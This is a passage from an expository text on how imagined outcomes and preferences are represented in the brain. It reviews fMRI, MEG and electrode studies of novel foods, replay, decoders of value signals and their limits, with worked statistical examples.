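### Foods nobody had tasted

An fMRI scan can't directly show that someone is thinking of tea, but researchers can get closer with a method called repetition suppression. Neurons that have just responded to something tend to respond less when it comes up again. So if activity in a region drops when one feature of an imagined scene repeats, but not when other features do, that region probably represents that feature. *Repetition Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly imagined familiar people in familiar places. Activity in the parahippocampal cortex, which helps represent locations, dropped when a place was repeated, but not when a person or a scenario linking the person and place was repeated.

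Barron, Dolan and Behrens, in *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories* (2013), used the same method to study how people value something they have never experienced. They invented 13 foods, including tea jelly, beetroot custard, pesto with Nutella, and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Each combined two familiar foods that the volunteers had never tasted together. The volunteers had no stored value for the taste of tea jelly, so they had to work out its value from what they knew about tea and jelly.

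In the first part of the experiment, 19 volunteers in an fMRI scanner saw pairs of the new foods and chose one from each pair, without tasting or smelling either. Afterwards they bid for the foods in an auction. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, rose with the value of the food they chose. This activity doesn't show how the volunteers arrived at that value.

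The researchers picked two of the new foods for each volunteer, such as tea jelly and the smoothie, and let the volunteer taste the four ingredients separately. The volunteers then learned to match two abstract shapes to each food, until they were correct about 98% of the time. In the scanner, each shape was a cue to imagine its food as vividly as possible. Because the cues were shapes, a drop in brain activity could not come from seeing similar pictures of food twice in a row.

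The researchers made two comparisons.

| Comparison | What a drop in activity would suggest | Where activity dropped in the first third of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tea jelly straight after tea, against tea jelly straight after avocado | Imagining tea jelly reactivates the memory of tea | Medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus |
| Tea straight after jelly, against tea straight after avocado | The memories of tea and jelly have become linked, because they were active together | Medial prefrontal cortex only |

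People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to remember events. Its involvement suggests that the volunteers were combining memories of the ingredients.

A second group of 19 people makes it less likely that the volunteers were only responding to the word "tea" in the name "tea jelly". This group learned the same names and shapes, but each person had tasted all the new foods once beforehand. Their brain response to tea jelly was suppressed less after tea than the first group's, clearly in the hippocampus but only marginally in the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.053). They valued the foods about as highly as the first group and identified them just as accurately. Tasting tea jelly once seems to have given them a memory of it, so they no longer had to imagine it from its parts.

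Imagination eventually had a similar effect. In the rest of the experiment, the link between the new foods and their ingredients weakened in the first group, who still hadn't tasted anything new. They were getting better at the task, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention. Barron and colleagues suggest that repeatedly imagining tea jelly had created a memory of it. *Re-Imagining the Future* also found that the hippocampus becomes less involved when people repeat a simulation of a future event.

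This is a practical problem for one-step hypotheticals. The first time someone imagines living in Lisbon, they may build the picture from memories of trams, heat and a holiday. By the tenth time, they may be recalling that earlier picture and how they felt about it. Armstrong's rule of treating each prompt as if it were the first in its period would help if the person hasn't already imagined Lisbon many times on their own.

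Barron and colleagues also found that the ingredient memories were more strongly linked in people who valued the new foods more highly, with a correlation of 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex. The study had only 19 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. If the correlation is real, the measure of what people imagined depends partly on how much they liked it. People might, for instance, imagine an appetising dessert more intensely than a revolting one.

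Another limitation is that the instructions told people to imagine each food vividly, and the repetition tests came from that task rather than from the choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can build a new outcome out of memories, but weaker evidence that they do so when they simply choose.

### Imagined meetings

Most imagined outcomes have many more parts than a new food with two ingredients. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex supports affective future simulation by integrating distributed knowledge* (2014), Benoit, Szpunar and Schacter used fMRI to study imagined encounters with people and places that the participants knew. They concluded that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the region in the food experiment, helps bring together what a person knows about the parts of an episode. They also concluded that it represents how the whole episode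 would feel, which may differ from how the person feels about the parts. For example, someone might enjoy meeting an old friend at a café they find dull, but hate meeting an old boss there.

If one brain region both combines what a person knows into an imagined event and tracks how much they like it, its activity is hard to interpret. Suppose the region responds more when Anna imagines meeting her sister at the café than when she imagines meeting a neighbour. She may like the idea more, or she may know her sister better and so have more knowledge to combine. People tend to know more about those they like, so the two explanations will often predict the same activity.

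*The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* reviews an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues that has a similar ambiguity. People imagined enjoyable events happening now or in the future, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was less active for future events. Those with a smaller drop were more willing to wait for larger rewards a week later. Mitchell and colleagues took the drop to mean that people simulate distant rewards less fully. It could also mean that people simulate them just as fully but care about them less.

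Imagining an episode may also change what a person likes. According to *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, people who imagined meeting someone they liked at a place they felt neutral about came to like the place more. The effect resembles conditioning, in which a neutral thing gains value by appearing alongside something good, but here people only imagined the pairing. If Anna imagines her sister at the café while a researcher scans her brain, she may like the café more afterward.

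### Thinking of the next step

In these experiments, people imagined things because someone asked them to. Recordings of people thinking about an outcome while they choose would be more informative. In 2015, researchers at New York University and Columbia University tried to make such recordings using a version of the two-step task in which they could recognise each possible outcome from brain activity.

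Twenty people took part. Each trial began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One of the faces and one of the tools always led to a pair of body-part pictures, and the others always led to a pair of scenes. The participant then picked one picture from the pair and won either a dollar or nothing. As in the original task, the chances of a reward drifted over time.

Suppose a participant picks a face, gets the scenes and wins a dollar. If the next trial starts with tools, a planner will favour the tool that leads to the scenes. A model-free learner won't, because it has raised only the value of the face. Participants' choices showed a mixture of planning and model-free learning, and some people planned much more than others.

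The researchers chose these categories because scenes and body parts activate different regions of the brain. They located these regions in each participant with a separate scan. On 68 of the 272 trials, two grey boxes appeared in place of the scenes or body parts. Activity in the scene region on those trials couldn't come from seeing a scene afterwards, so it might come from thinking about one.

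People whose choices showed more planning also had more brain activity for the category they had chosen, relative to the other (p = 0.036). This relationship remained when the researchers used only trials on which people had chosen the same category as the time before. The check addressed the possibility that activity left over from the previous trial might have explained the result, since planners and habitual choosers see the categories in different orders.

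People with more activity for the coming category had *weaker* model-free prediction errors in the striatum. The correlation was large (−0.73), but it comes from only 20 people, so its exact size is uncertain. This is evidence against the possibility that more motivated people both plan more and have stronger brain responses of every kind, because their model-free signals should then have been stronger too.

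The experiment also helps show whether people look ahead, which their choices alone can't establish. A participant who wins a dollar could immediately give credit to both the face and the tool that lead to the scenes, then choose like a planner on the next trial without looking ahead. This wouldn't produce brain activity for scenes at the moment of choice, so the recordings suggest that at least some people did look ahead. However, they may not have worked through the future step by step. Seeing the tool might simply bring scenes to mind, much as a successor representation stores where each situation tends to lead.

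fMRI is too slow to show clearly whether thinking about the scenes led participants to choose a tool, or whether they chose first and then expected to see the scenes. There is modest evidence against the second explanation. On trials with more activity for the coming category, a signal of model-based value in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was also stronger (p = 0.041). A second region showed only a tendency in the same direction.

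The measure is also better at detecting a plan than a comparison. Suppose that imagining a category raises activity in its region by 1 unit. Someone who pictures both scenes and body parts before choosing scenes has a difference of 1 − 1 = 0, while someone who pictures only scenes has a difference of 1. The measure would therefore miss the first person's comparison, even though a momentary preference consists of just this kind of comparison.

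### Slow choices between snacks

Bornstein and Daw (2013), in *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards*, asked whether planning relies on the same memory systems that people use to learn how things are related. Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, asked a similar question about choices between two familiar snacks. People take longer to choose when they like the two snacks about equally, even though they might be expected to know already whether they prefer, say, crisps to chocolate.

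A common explanation is that people accumulate evidence until they have enough. In the simplest version, evidence for one snack over the other starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, which is larger when the values are further apart. Random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses when the evidence reaches B in favour of either snack. With noise of a standard size, the average decision time and the probability of choosing the better snack are

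T = (B / v) × tanh(B × v)

P(better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × B × v))

With B set to 1, a decision between snacks whose values are far apart (v = 2) takes 0.48 units of time, and the person chooses the better snack 98% of the time. When the values are close (v = 0.5), the decision takes 0.92 units and the person chooses the better snack 73% of the time.

Bakkour and colleagues used a comparison task in which people judged whether a cloud of flickering dots contained more blue or yellow ones. The evidence came from the screen, where new dots appeared every moment. But a picture of a chocolate bar doesn't change, so looking at it for longer supplies little new information. Bakkour and colleagues proposed that in that case people generate the evidence themselves by remembering, comparing and imagining, with the help of the hippocampus.

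Researchers scanned 30 people who had eaten nothing for four hours. Each had already bid for 60 snacks with $3 of real money, which showed how much they valued each snack. In the scanner, participants made 210 choices between pairs of snacks and 210 judgements about dots. They knew they would receive one of the snacks they chose. The researchers also used a memory test to find which parts of the hippocampus were active when participants recognised objects they had seen two days earlier.

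People took longer to decide when the snacks were closer in value or when the dots were more evenly mixed. In memory-related parts of the hippocampus, activity increased with decision time more for snacks than for dots. If this activity reflected only how long a decision took, it should have increased equally in both tasks.

Bakkour and colleagues checked several other explanations. People have to use memory to recognise snacks but not dots, which could make the hippocampus more active for snacks overall. But that wouldn't explain why activity rose with the time each choice took. The result also held when the researchers compared only decisions of similar lengths, and when they accounted for how difficult each choice was, based on how close the snacks were in value.

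Bakkour and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which thought process was responsible. Someone might have imagined the taste of the crisps, remembered eating them on a train, or compared how salty they were with how sweet the chocolate was. An fMRI correlation also can't establish that the choice depends on the hippocampus, so they then tested patients with damage to it.

They do raise the possibility that people consider one aspect after another until one produces a strong enough preference, instead of adding up evidence. The usual equations can fit both processes about equally well. If people do choose one aspect at a time, a slow choice between snacks might involve several partial preferences, such as "crisps are saltier, and I want salt" followed by "chocolate is more filling". The final choice might reflect only the last of these, so someone interrupted a second earlier could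 have given a different answer.

### Replay

MEG can track brain activity that changes too quickly for fMRI to follow. When a rat rests or pauses at a junction, hippocampal cells that usually fire when it is in particular places can fire in a rapid sequence, as though it were running along a route. Researchers call this replay, and they use MEG to look for something similar in people.

Liu, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *Experience replay is associated with efficient non-local learning*, designed a task that separates what people learn about an option by trying it from what they can infer about other options. Suppose a traveller takes the train to a beach and finds it wonderful. A bus also goes there via a harbour. The traveller can learn something about the bus without riding it, but only by connecting the beach with the harbour and the harbour with the bus.

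Going backwards makes this efficient. If the beach is worth 10 and each earlier stage takes on the value of the next, a backward pass gives 10 to the harbour and then 10 to the bus. A forward pass would update the bus while the harbour was still worth 0, and then the harbour, so the bus would gain value only on a second pass.

Liu and colleagues found backward replay after people received a reward. Brain activity corresponding to states the participants were not currently experiencing appeared in reverse order, with about 160 milliseconds between states. An fMRI scanner that takes an image every two seconds would blur about 12 of these steps together. Stronger replay was associated with more efficient learning about options elsewhere in the task.

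The replay was also selective. Mattar and Daw, in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, had proposed that the brain should replay whatever would most improve future choices:

priority = need × gain

Need is how often the person expects to be in a situation again, and gain is how much replaying it would improve each choice they make there. Priority is need multiplied by gain. If the traveller will pass the bus stop eight times this month and replaying the route would improve each choice by 1 point, its priority is 8. If they will pass the ferry twice and replay would improve each choice by 3 points, its priority is 6. In the MEG experiment, replay was stronger for experiences that would be more useful later, as the theory predicts.

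It is less certain whether replay causes the learning. *Experience replay supports non-local learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, said in its summary that replay "facilitated" learning. The published version says only that the two are linked. This is safer because a person who paid closer attention after a reward might both replay more and learn more.

This replay happened after a reward and before any later choice that depended on it. Part of the evaluation may therefore be over by the time someone chooses, and a researcher who records only the moment of choice would miss that part.

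Replay may also have nothing to do with evaluation. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for ordering objects, then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. While resting, the participants replayed the new objects in the order the rule implied, not the order they had seen. So replay can follow a mental model instead of repeating the past, even when nobody is choosing anything. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people plan in one environment while keeping another in memory, and distinguished replay for planning from replay that preserves memories. Someone who replays the route to an old school may be preserving the memory, not considering whether to go back.

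There is also evidence from unpleasant outcomes. Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, recorded brain activity in people learning to avoid harm and linked their use of a mental model to the reactivation of particular states. We therefore can't tell from reactivation alone whether a person wants to reach a state or avoid it.

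### How researchers detect replay

Researchers have to infer replayed sequences from MEG recordings. They first show each picture many times and train a program to recognise the activity it evokes. They then run the program on the rest of the recording to estimate, moment by moment, how strongly each picture is present. Finally, they test whether a rise in the estimate for one picture tends to precede a rise for the next by some fixed interval.

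The program may misread imagined pictures because it learns from people who are looking at pictures, and imagining a picture may produce a different pattern. Brain rhythms, some of which repeat about ten times a second, can also make unrelated estimates rise and fall at regular intervals. Testing many intervals increases the risk of false positives. An analysis that tried 60 intervals in both directions would make 120 comparisons, and about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Careful researchers therefore shuffle the picture labels many times and check that the result for the real sequence is stronger than the strongest results in the shuffled data.

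Electrodes inside the brain avoid some of these problems. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin. These electrodes can pick up ripples, which are bursts of very fast activity in the hippocampus that often coincide with replay. A ripple indicates only that replay may be happening, so researchers still have to recognise the activity for each state to find out what the person is replaying.

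### From many trials to one thought

These experiments depend on averages, but a momentary preference may occur only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher can tell from a single trial whether someone is thinking of a scene or a body part with 60% accuracy. If the person thinks of the same category on 67 trials and the researcher goes with the majority, the researcher will be right about 95% of the time, but the guess for any one trial will still have a 40% chance of being wrong. Averaging also assumes that the person has the same thought on each trial. The food experiment suggests that this may not hold, since people's thoughts about tea jelly changed as they kept imagining it.

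The categories are also coarse. Activity in a scene region could show that Maya was thinking of a place, but not whether it was the bedroom or the street. To distinguish the two, researchers would need recordings of her thinking about each, and they would have to know in advance which possibilities to include. Studies of human replay avoid this problem by teaching people short sequences of a few pictures, but nobody has a list of what Maya might imagine when she wonders what it would be like to live somewhere.

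Even a perfect record of what someone pictured while choosing between two flats would not reveal which one they preferred, because they might spend longer imagining the flat they want or the one that worries them. In the experiment with scenes and body parts, the researchers knew which category each participant favoured from the button they pressed. The scans added only evidence that some participants had that category in mind.

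## Predicting preferences from brain activity

Researchers look for value signals to find out which outcomes people like, and not only which ones they have in mind. A value signal is brain activity that rises and falls with how much a person wants or likes an option. Researchers usually find these signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum. If the signals were reliable enough, a researcher could record Anna's brain activity while she looked at a cup of tea and a cup of coffee, and predict which she would take if offered both.

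The prediction comes from a decoder, a statistical model trained to predict a mental state or a choice from brain activity.

### Training and testing a decoder

Suppose Anna looks at pictures of snacks in an fMRI scanner and later chooses one snack from each of 100 pairs. A researcher trains the decoder on the recordings and her choices for 80 of the pairs. The decoder assigns a weight to each small block of the brain and adjusts the weights until the weighted total of activity is usually higher for the snack she chose. The researcher then gives the decoder only the recordings for the other 20 pairs and counts how often it predicts her choice.

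The separate test matters because a scan contains thousands of blocks, while the decoder learns from only 80 choices. With so many weights to adjust, it could match all 80 choices even if Anna had made them by tossing a coin. Researchers usually repeat the procedure, holding back a different 20 pairs each time, until they have tested every pair.

Researchers compare a decoder's accuracy with chance performance, the score it would get without any information from the brain. For two equally likely options, this is 50%. But if Anna buys only 30% of the products she sees, a decoder that always predicts "no" is right 70% of the time, so one that scores 65% is below chance. A score above chance can still be luck. A decoder that guesses at random between two equally likely options will get at least 61 of 100 right about 2% of the time, and at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time.

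Prediction accuracy can be quite low. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted people's choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. One of the two brain regions behind this result, the middle occipital gyrus, processes visual information. The decoder may therefore have detected colours or shapes that people happened to like, or how closely they looked, rather than a judgement that one package was better.

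Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. Suppose the signal for each snack is its value to Anna plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. If two snacks differ in value by Δ, the one she prefers will have the higher signal with probability

P(correct) = Φ(Δ / (σ × √2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If σ is 3, the prediction is right 88% of the time when Δ is 5, but only 59% of the time when Δ is 1. An experiment with many lopsided pairs will therefore report a higher accuracy than one with close pairs, even if the brain signal is equally good in both. The decoder also does best where Anna needs it least, since she could easily say which of two very different snacks she wants.

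### Predictions without a choice

In 2009 Maël Lebreton and colleagues tested whether value signals appear in the brain even when people aren't asked to judge value. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner looked at pictures of faces, houses and paintings. Sometimes they rated how pleasant a picture was, and sometimes they judged the age of the face, house or painting. Activity in a network that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum varied with their preferences in both tasks.

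Predicting preferences from brain activity appeals to anyone worried that asking about a preference helps to create it. If Anna's brain activity varies with how much she likes a painting while she is guessing its age, a researcher might learn something about her taste without asking about it. But the activity might instead reflect something that goes along with liking, such as paying more attention to the painting.

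Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from non-choice*, recorded brain activity while people looked at items without choosing between them. Activity in parts of the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex predicted which of the same items people chose later, outside the scanner. The researchers used only regions they had picked in advance, which avoided the risk of searching the whole brain and finding a region that matched the choices by chance. They concluded that these regions represent value in a similar way whether or not a choice is required.

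These predictions concerned items that the participants had already seen in the scanner. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) tried something more ambitious. They recorded brain responses when people had no decision to make, and tried to infer from them what people would choose if given the chance. They tested their models on items, and on groups of people, that the models had not been trained on. They made the fairly modest claim that the predictions were accurate enough to show the approach was feasible.

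A decoder trained on Anna's own choices can predict her preferences for new snacks, but only after she has made many choices. A decoder trained on other people could predict her preferences immediately, provided her value signal resembles theirs. That assumption is risky for someone with unusual tastes or an unusual brain, whose preferences may also be the hardest for a researcher to guess without a decoder.

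A decoder can also predict strangers' choices without detecting their preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer chocolate to rice cakes. A decoder that identifies chocolate from activity in visual areas, and always predicts that people will choose it, will be correct for about 70% of new people. To show that brain recordings improve the prediction, researchers have to compare the decoder with always guessing the more popular option, and this comparison matters most for the 30% who don't share the majority's preference.

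### Imagined purchases and real ones

Most outcomes that a value-learning system would need to know about can't be physically presented to participants, so researchers can only ask people to imagine them. They therefore need to know whether an imagined choice produces the same value signal as a real one.

In 2011, Min Jeong Kang and colleagues compared real and hypothetical choices by scanning people as they decided whether to buy consumer goods. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum followed the value of the goods in both conditions, but more strongly when the purchases were real. The researchers found no sign that people use a separate valuation system for hypothetical choices.

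Suppose the signals for two lamps are 10 and 6 in a real choice and 5 and 3 in a hypothetical one. The lamp Anna prefers has the higher signal in both cases, so a decoder could still rank them correctly. But if the decoder has learned from real purchases that people buy things with a signal above 5.5, it will wrongly predict that she wouldn't buy either lamp. Weaker signals are also harder to distinguish from noise. In the earlier example with σ at 3, halving the difference between two snacks from 5 to 2.5 reduces the accuracy from 88% to 72%.

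This is mildly encouraging for one-step hypotheticals. Comparisons between imagined outcomes may still be reliable, though judgements about whether an outcome is good enough to act on are less so. However, Kang and colleagues used goods that people knew how to buy. Someone who imagines moving to Lisbon has to construct far more of the outcome, so the weakening may be greater or vary more from one outcome to another.

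### Two options in one decision

Accurate predictions across many choices don't show what happens during any one of them. In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis came closer to observing this by recording from electrodes in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. The electrodes picked up both the firing of individual neurons and the electrical activity around them, which provided enough data to decode a single trial from moment to moment.

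*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, by Hayden and Niv, describes how the decoder was trained. The monkeys saw pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, with two pictures for each amount. On most trials a monkey chose between two pictures, but on some it saw only one. The decoder learned to recognise which of the four amounts was on offer more accurately than the 25% expected by chance.

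When two pictures were available, the decoded activity alternated between their values, as if the monkey were considering each picture in turn. The timing of the alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver.

This is probably as close as anyone has come to watching a momentary preference form, but it also shows that a brief recording could easily mislead. If a monkey is choosing between 0.30 and 0.10 millilitres, a researcher who reads the activity at one instant may find the pattern for 0.10 because the monkey happens to be considering the smaller drink. A researcher who waits until both patterns have appeared can work out that 0.30 is more, but then the researcher has made the comparison. The alternation is consistent with the monkey comparing the two values, and also with another part of its brain making the choice in a different way.

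People's value signals also change during a decision. *The decision value computations in the vmPFC and striatum* (Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel, 2011) reports that the signal in these regions follows the value of the item a person is looking at minus the value of the other item. If chocolate is worth 5 to Anna and crisps are worth 3, the signal corresponds to +2 while she looks at the chocolate and −2 while she looks at the crisps, even though her preference hasn't changed. A researcher could correct for this by tracking her eyes, but if she were choosing between two flats she had to imagine, it would be harder to track which one she was attending to.

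Researchers can also record faster and more local signals in people with electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment. In 2019 Florian Mormann and colleagues reported that single neurons in the left amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, encoded how much patients valued things, regardless of the task. In 2020 Alizée Lopez-Persem and colleagues reported similarly automatic value signals from electrodes in the prefrontal cortex and elsewhere. These findings support Lebreton's without relying on blood flow. They are evidence that the human brain responds to value even when no one asks about it, but they don't show the step-by-step alternation that Rich and Wallis found in monkeys.

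### Choosing without a scale of value

Hayden and Niv accept that brain activity often correlates with value, but doubt that the brain usually gives every option a number on a common scale and picks the highest. They point out that a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and someone who needs to travel can choose the car, without working out what either is worth. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of expert billiards players, who make shots as if they had mastered geometry but don't need to know any. Similarly, people may choose as if they calculated values without actually doing so.

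A swarm of bees can also choose a home without anything in the swarm computing each site's total value. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout roughly checks three or four of these and, when it returns, signals how enthusiastic it is about the site. Sites then gain or lose supporters until one wins. Someone who recorded the scouts would find signals that correlated with site quality, and might conclude that the swarm had computed each site's total value.

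Hayden and Niv base more specific doubts on recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex. In an early experiment with monkeys, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was the better option A, and strongly to B when the alternative was the worse option C. If the neurons encoded B's value on a common scale, their response to B should not have changed with the alternative. In experiments that presented two options one after the other, the response to the second option varied with the difference between the two options' values. Even the response to the first option reflected how likely the animal was to choose it. Hayden and Niv think such signals may reflect the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared.

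Hayden and Niv also suspect that some of the neurons respond to an outcome's identity rather than its value. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for valuable options, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. In an experiment with only three options, a neuron that responds mainly to one of them will sometimes appear to follow value by chance. Even the decoder used by Rich and Wallis may have learned to distinguish four kinds of outcome without placing them on a scale. Hayden and Niv propose checking whether two offers of 0.05 millilitres together produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10, as they should if the neurons encode value. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

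Other researchers read the evidence differently. *Transformation of stimulus value signals into motor commands during simple choice* cites recordings in which orbitofrontal neurons encoded an option's value regardless of which option the animal chose, which would make them an input to the decision. Research on bundles, which are options with more than one part, is a more direct reply. A person may find a cake with more strawberries and less icing exactly as good as one with fewer strawberries and more icing. Economists draw an indifference curve through all the combinations that the person finds equally good. If the brain puts bundles on a single scale, the signal should stay the same along a curve and rise from one curve to a better one.

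*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* reports that when people chose between bundles of two milkshakes, activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex differed between indifference curves but not along them. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* makes the same case for individual orbitofrontal neurons. These findings are hard to explain if the signals only identify outcomes, because different milkshake mixtures on the same curve produced the same response.

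These findings don't rule out every alternative explanation, since equally good milkshakes may also attract equal attention. When participants bid for the milkshakes instead of choosing between them, their bids confirmed the same indifference curves, so their rankings were stable. But the bids were associated with activity in different regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and dorsal striatum. A decoder trained on choices might therefore fail on bids, even for somebody whose preferences hadn't changed.

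The dispute over a common scale matters less for momentary preferences than it seems, because people can compare two outcomes without giving either a number. A signal that depends on the alternative, like the monkeys' response to option B, might even be a more direct trace of Anna's comparison than a fixed value would be. But the result would be hard to reuse, because an observer who knew only that tea beat coffee and juice beat water couldn't infer how tea compares with juice.

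Hayden and Niv's other suggestion, that people often learn directly which action to take without learning what each action is worth, is a more serious threat. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns this way may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action and gets as much juice as it can. But an observer who read the tendencies as values would conclude that the fourth action was worth no more than the first, when it is worth as much as the third.

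An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn an option's value relative to the alternative it was paired with. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. For example, the worse winning option might give £1 on a quarter of trials, for an average gain of 25p, while the better losing option costs £1 on a quarter of trials, for an average loss of 25p. When participants later had to choose between two such options, they tended to pick the one that lost money, because they had learned to favour it over an even worse alternative. If we inferred their preferences from a decoder that predicted these choices perfectly, we would conclude that they preferred losing money to winning it.

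### Choosing the worst item

In nearly all of these experiments, people try to choose the option they like best. The option they value most is then also the one that best fits their goal, so brain activity that appears to track value might instead track fit with the goal. In 2019, Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav separated the two by asking people to pick the best item from some sets and the worst item from others.

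Three behavioural studies and one fMRI study found that how well the items fit a person's goal explained both choices and brain activity better than how rewarding the items were. An unappealing set of items, for example, fits the goal of choosing the worst one. If the usual value signal measured reward, it should have risen with the items' value whether people were choosing the best item or the worst. The scans also showed separate signals of expected reward, so the brain did register how good the items were, but not in the activity that a researcher would have used based on earlier studies.

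Suppose a decoder is trained on Anna's ordinary choices, where a high signal for a drink means she will pick it. A researcher then asks her which drink she would least like, and the signal is higher for coffee because that is the drink she is going to name. If the decoder treats the signal as liking, it will report that coffee is her favourite. The same reversal makes it impossible to rule out the anti-rational coffee-lover from behaviour alone, but here an ordinary question produces it.

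In the laboratory, researchers know what they asked, so they can correct for the question's effect on the brain signal. This is harder elsewhere, because people set their own goals and switch between them. Someone looking through flats may first search for ones to reject and only later for one to rent, so a high signal could indicate dislike at first and preference later.

Confidence causes a similar problem. In 2015 Lebreton and colleagues found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflects both how much people like something and how sure they are of their rating. People tend to be surest about things they love or hate. Suppose someone rates foods from −5 to 5, and activity equals the rating plus 0.3 times its square, with the square standing for confidence. A food rated 0 produces activity of 0, but a food rated −4 produces −4 + 4.8 = 0.8, so the signal is higher for the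 food they strongly dislike.

Attention can alter the preference itself. In one procedure, people see pictures of snacks and press a button whenever they hear a tone, which always accompanies the same few snacks. They get no reward and no new information about the food, yet they become more likely to choose those few snacks over others they had valued equally. *Enhanced Bottom-Up and Reduced Top-Down fMRI Activity* reports higher activity in visual and auditory regions when people made these choices soon after training, so the snacks may have become more noticeable rather than more desirable.

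A researcher could interpret this in two ways. People may now want those snacks more, in which case the procedure has changed a real preference in an unusual way. Or the snacks may merely catch people's eye, without changing what they want. Hayden and Niv favour distinguishing preference from economic value here, and note that activity in supposed value regions changes along with the choices. Both interpretations predict that change in activity, so researchers can't use it to tell which is right.

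### Errors in the training data

Every decoder learns from examples that a researcher has labelled with a choice or a rating, so it also learns any errors in the labels. Even careful measures of preference disagree. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* describes 24 people who rated individual foods, pieces of music and magazines. The researchers used the average ratings to infer which of two categories each person preferred, and later asked them directly. The inferred and stated preferences matched 84% of the time on average.

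Random errors are the lesser problem. Suppose for illustration that 84% of the labels are right, that the errors fall at random, and that a decoder detects the person's true preference with accuracy *a*. Its prediction matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

0.84 × a + 0.16 × (1 − a)

The 61.2% accuracy measured in the food package study would then imply a true accuracy of about 66%. Even a perfect decoder would score only 84%, because every wrong label would count as an error.

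Systematic errors are worse. If Anna always picks the snack on the left when she is tired, or always picks the one that came with a tone, the decoder may learn to detect tiredness or the memory of the tone. It will then predict her choices better than a decoder that detects only what she wants. The researcher couldn't discover the problem from the decoder's accuracy, because the later choices used to test it contain the same error.

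Some neuroscientists think that brain recordings solve this. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* acknowledges that economists could only measure values from choices, and then used those values to explain the choices. It proposes finding neurons whose activity reliably correlates with values inferred from choices, and then using those neurons to measure value independently. If an animal chooses A although its neurons respond more to B, researchers have evidence that something went wrong between valuing the options and choosing one.

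Neural recordings can help locate where an error arises. If neurons respond the same way to an apple whether it comes first or second, but a monkey chooses it more often when it comes second, the bias probably arises after the neurons have responded, which choices alone could not show.

But the conclusion depends on the earlier choices that the researchers used to identify the neurons. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To show that some neurons track value and not just expressed preference, a researcher would have to find cases in which the two differ, and recognising those cases would require another way of measuring value. The article on indifference curves in individual neurons takes a firmer position, describing preferences that can't be observed in choice as "bound to be capricious and unreliable". On that view, a brain signal that contradicted someone's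 choices would be a reason to doubt the signal.

In at least one case, brain activity forecast an outcome better than choices did. *When Brain Beats Behavior* describes people who decided in a scanner whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was higher for projects they went on to fund, even before they could indicate a decision. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also predicted their decisions, but only later in the presentation. The early nucleus accumbens activity helped to forecast which projects raised enough money on the internet weeks afterwards, while the participants' decisions did not.

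One explanation is that the early response reflects a simple attraction that many people share, while the final decision also reflects circumstances particular to each person. If so, the brain signal predicted the market better than the participants' decisions did because it left out some of those circumstances. The researchers could also check the forecast against the money that people outside the experiment gave. No similar check exists for what one person wanted at a particular moment.

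A decoder might still catch an occasional slip, such as reaching for the wrong snack. Suppose Anna's choices between two snacks match her preferences 90% of the time, the decoder is right 66% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The probability that she is right and the decoder is wrong is 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.306, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.066. When they disagree, her choice is therefore right about 82% of the time. A researcher should trust the decoder over her choice only if it is more than 90% accurate, and establishing that would require knowing how often her choices are wrong.

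## Brain damage and stimulation: what evaluation depends on

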